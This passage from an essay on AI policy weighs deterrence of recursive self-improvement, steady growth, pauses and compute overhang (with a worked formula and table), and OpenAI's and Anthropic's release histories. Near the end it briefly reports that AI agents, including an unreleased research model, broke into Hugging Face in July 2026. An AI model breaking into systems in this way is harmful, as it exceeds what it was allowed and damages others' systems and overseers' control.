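Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, gives the plan a mixed review. The plan's methods for controlling a recursion seem insufficient to him, and he adds that good methods, if they existed, would be a reason to go ahead rather than a reason for deterrence. He also finds it unclear what a few months of sabotage would achieve, even if it worked.

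A defender of steady growth can answer that a year is very valuable if Amodei is right about how much researchers can learn from current models. Steady growth would also keep giving them new models to study. Companies would use chips as they bought them, so there would be no rebound like the one after a pause. The realistic alternative to steady growth may be a race with no limit.

If researchers need six months to make each doubling safe, the figure used earlier, they can deal with four doublings in two years. The recursion would produce ten or more in that time, and steady growth at the recent rate would produce between six and seven. Safeguards would fall behind in both cases, though less badly under steady growth. At METR's older rate there would be only three or four doublings, and safeguards would keep up. The defenders' case therefore depends on either faster safety research or a slower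 pace than today's. In Delaney's version of their position, the two countries "slowly and safely increase their AI capabilities together", but a hundredfold increase in two years is hard to describe as slow.

### How an overhang arises

The defenders' point about a rebound depends on overhang, the unused potential that builds up during a restraint. Suppose governments ban large training runs for a year but leave everything else alone. Factories keep making chips, companies keep buying them, and researchers think of better methods and try them on small models. When the ban ends, developers have a year's worth of extra chips and ideas to use at once.

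Let k be the share of the normal growth in inputs that continues during a pause of P months, and D the usual doubling time. After developers have used what they stored up, the lasting delay is

(1 − k) × P

and the time horizon has jumped by a factor of 2 to the power kP/D. For a one-year pause and a 3.6-month doubling time, this gives:

| Share of input growth that continues | Lasting delay | Jump after the pause |
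|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | None |
| A quarter | 9 months | 1.8 times |
| Half | 6 months | 3.2 times |
| Three quarters | 3 months | 5.7 times |
| All | None | 10 times |

Even in the bottom row, AI only returns to where it would have been without the pause. Overhang alone can therefore make a pause useless, but people who say a pause would backfire need a further reason to think AI would end up ahead of that baseline.

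### Whether overhangs are real

Chess is good evidence that computers can do much more than their current software achieves. In 2020, Michael Hippke ran modern chess software at the speeds of older machines and concluded that it could have beaten the world champion in 1994 on an ordinary desktop computer. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion until 1997, and it ran on a supercomputer. Programmers needed years to find the methods that existing hardware could already run, so chess programs improved gradually rather than suddenly.

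Reinforcement learning is a more recent case. Companies had the technique and the chips, but they put relatively little of their compute into it for language models until late 2024, when they began to use much more. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that this could bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached about two and a quarter hours. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but Greenblatt saw no very large jumps. Unused potential seems to have produced a period of faster growth, which is less dangerous than a sudden leap but still shortens the time for safety work.

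Evidence from other technologies is weaker. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that had jumped back to their old trend after an interruption and found no good example. AI might be different, because a developer with enough chips can scale up a known method within months, whereas engineers can't double the height of a skyscraper just by buying more steel.

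Much of the potential might not build up. Companies buy chips to use them, so they would order far fewer if they expected a ban to last ten years. A six-month pause would hardly affect orders, but it would leave less time for chips to pile up. And if some methods work only at new scales of training, as Davidson suggests, researchers could not start looking for them until a ban on large runs ended.

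AI's role in research suggests the opposite. During a ban on training in 2023, researchers would have had to think of new methods on their own, whereas today they would have models that, if Cotra is right, multiply their labour about tenfold at the leading laboratory. A ban that covered training but not research could therefore leave a much larger store of ideas than the pause proposed in 2023 would have. How much larger depends on how far researchers can get without big experiments.

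### When a pause backfires

A pause could leave the world worse off than no pause if the jump that follows is dangerous. Safety researchers learn from each generation of models, and a threefold or tenfold jump would skip some generations. If researchers could have used those to find a serious fault while it was still harmless, the pause might reduce safety overall. That outcome is most likely when they have little left to learn from the existing models.

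A pause could also leave careless developers in the lead if they continued in secret or abroad. If everyone expected the pause to be short, companies might stockpile chips for the restart, which could increase the total supply. That would take AI above the baseline, which overhang alone cannot do.

Good design removes much of the problem. Governments could limit chip purchases as well as training, as some of the proposed agreements would. They could also lift the pause in stages. If a limit on the rate of growth replaced the pause and kept the doubling time at 3.6 months, developers could not use their stored chips and ideas all at once, and the full year's delay would last. The overhang would still exist, so the delay would depend on the limit holding. An overhang is dangerous when a restraint collapses suddenly, through a broken treaty or a change of government.

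By that standard, the stabilising strategy also creates an overhang. Steady growth avoids a stock of idle chips, but a ban on recursion keeps states from letting AI systems run the research, even as that option becomes more powerful every year. If the world's AI compute doubles every nine months, a government that broke the ban after two years would have about six times as much compute, and much better AI researchers to run on it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that by then states will be ready to supervise a slow recursion together. If deterrence fails first, the recursion could be faster than one that started today.

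### The argument for gradual release

AI companies have cited overhang to defend their own speed. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and released the model in steps between February and November. It later turned this caution into a different argument, which it called iterative deployment. Under this approach, OpenAI would release each improvement fairly soon, so that people could adapt to AI gradually and the company could learn from its mistakes while the stakes were low.

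In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a February 2023 post, Sam Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. They thought an early start would leave less of a compute overhang and so make a sudden takeoff less likely. Altman also wrote that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the compute they used for training.

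These are separate arguments. Frequent small releases can prevent a shock at any pace of development, including a slow one. The claim that AGI should come soon is about the pace itself, and it holds only if chips would otherwise accumulate faster than developers used them. In early 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was trying to raise trillions of dollars to expand the world's chip supply. Critics replied that someone worried about a compute overhang should not try to create so much more compute. A defender could say that OpenAI planned to use the chips as they arrived, but a larger supply would still make any later pause more likely to end in a sudden jump in capabilities.

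Anthropic at first drew the opposite conclusion about release. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it did not want to speed up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Within weeks, managers at Google declared a "code red", and investment in similar systems grew enormously. Anthropic released Claude the following March. ChatGPT let society learn about AI earlier, as OpenAI had said gradual release would, but it also attracted money and competition that left society less time to learn.

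Gradual release is also limited because companies now do so much with models they have not released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 included a research model that the public had never used, so no schedule of public releases, however gradual, would have prepared anyone for it.

### What should settle the word

The intentions behind a policy are a poor test of whether it counts as acceleration, because they are a poor guide to the pace of development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing partly by intention, and intentions do help predict what a government will do next. But Amodei wants the frontier to slow down and still concedes that a company in the lead "also accelerates the field". If only intentions counted, a company that regretted its own speed could not be said to accelerate development.

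Foreseeable effects are a better test. A government may build a chip factory purely to protect itself against an invasion of Taiwan, but if it can foresee that the chips will also train larger models, it should count that effect as part of the policy. An effect is a difference from some baseline, so this test needs one as well.

A halt is the wrong baseline for most purposes, because every policy except a halt would then count as acceleration. Comparison with the past trend is useful as a warning of danger, since it shows whether safety researchers have less time than they used to, but it would attribute to a government's policy a speedup that began before the government acted. The right way to judge a policy's effect is to compare what happens under it with what would probably happen without it.

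That comparison is open to abuse, because anyone who insists that the alternative is recursive self-improvement can call nearly any pace a slowdown. A company that doubled its speed and then cut it by a quarter could claim restraint while still moving at one and a half times its original speed. Governments could make this harder by publishing their baseline, with an uncertainty range and the expected doubling time, before they adopt a policy.

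On this test, deterring a recursion slows development to the extent that a recursion was likely, and subsidising chip factories speeds it up if the chips reach frontier laboratories sooner than they otherwise would. A treaty that capped growth at one doubling every 3.6 months might restrain both countries, but it would also officially approve a pace almost twice as fast as the one METR reported in March 2025.
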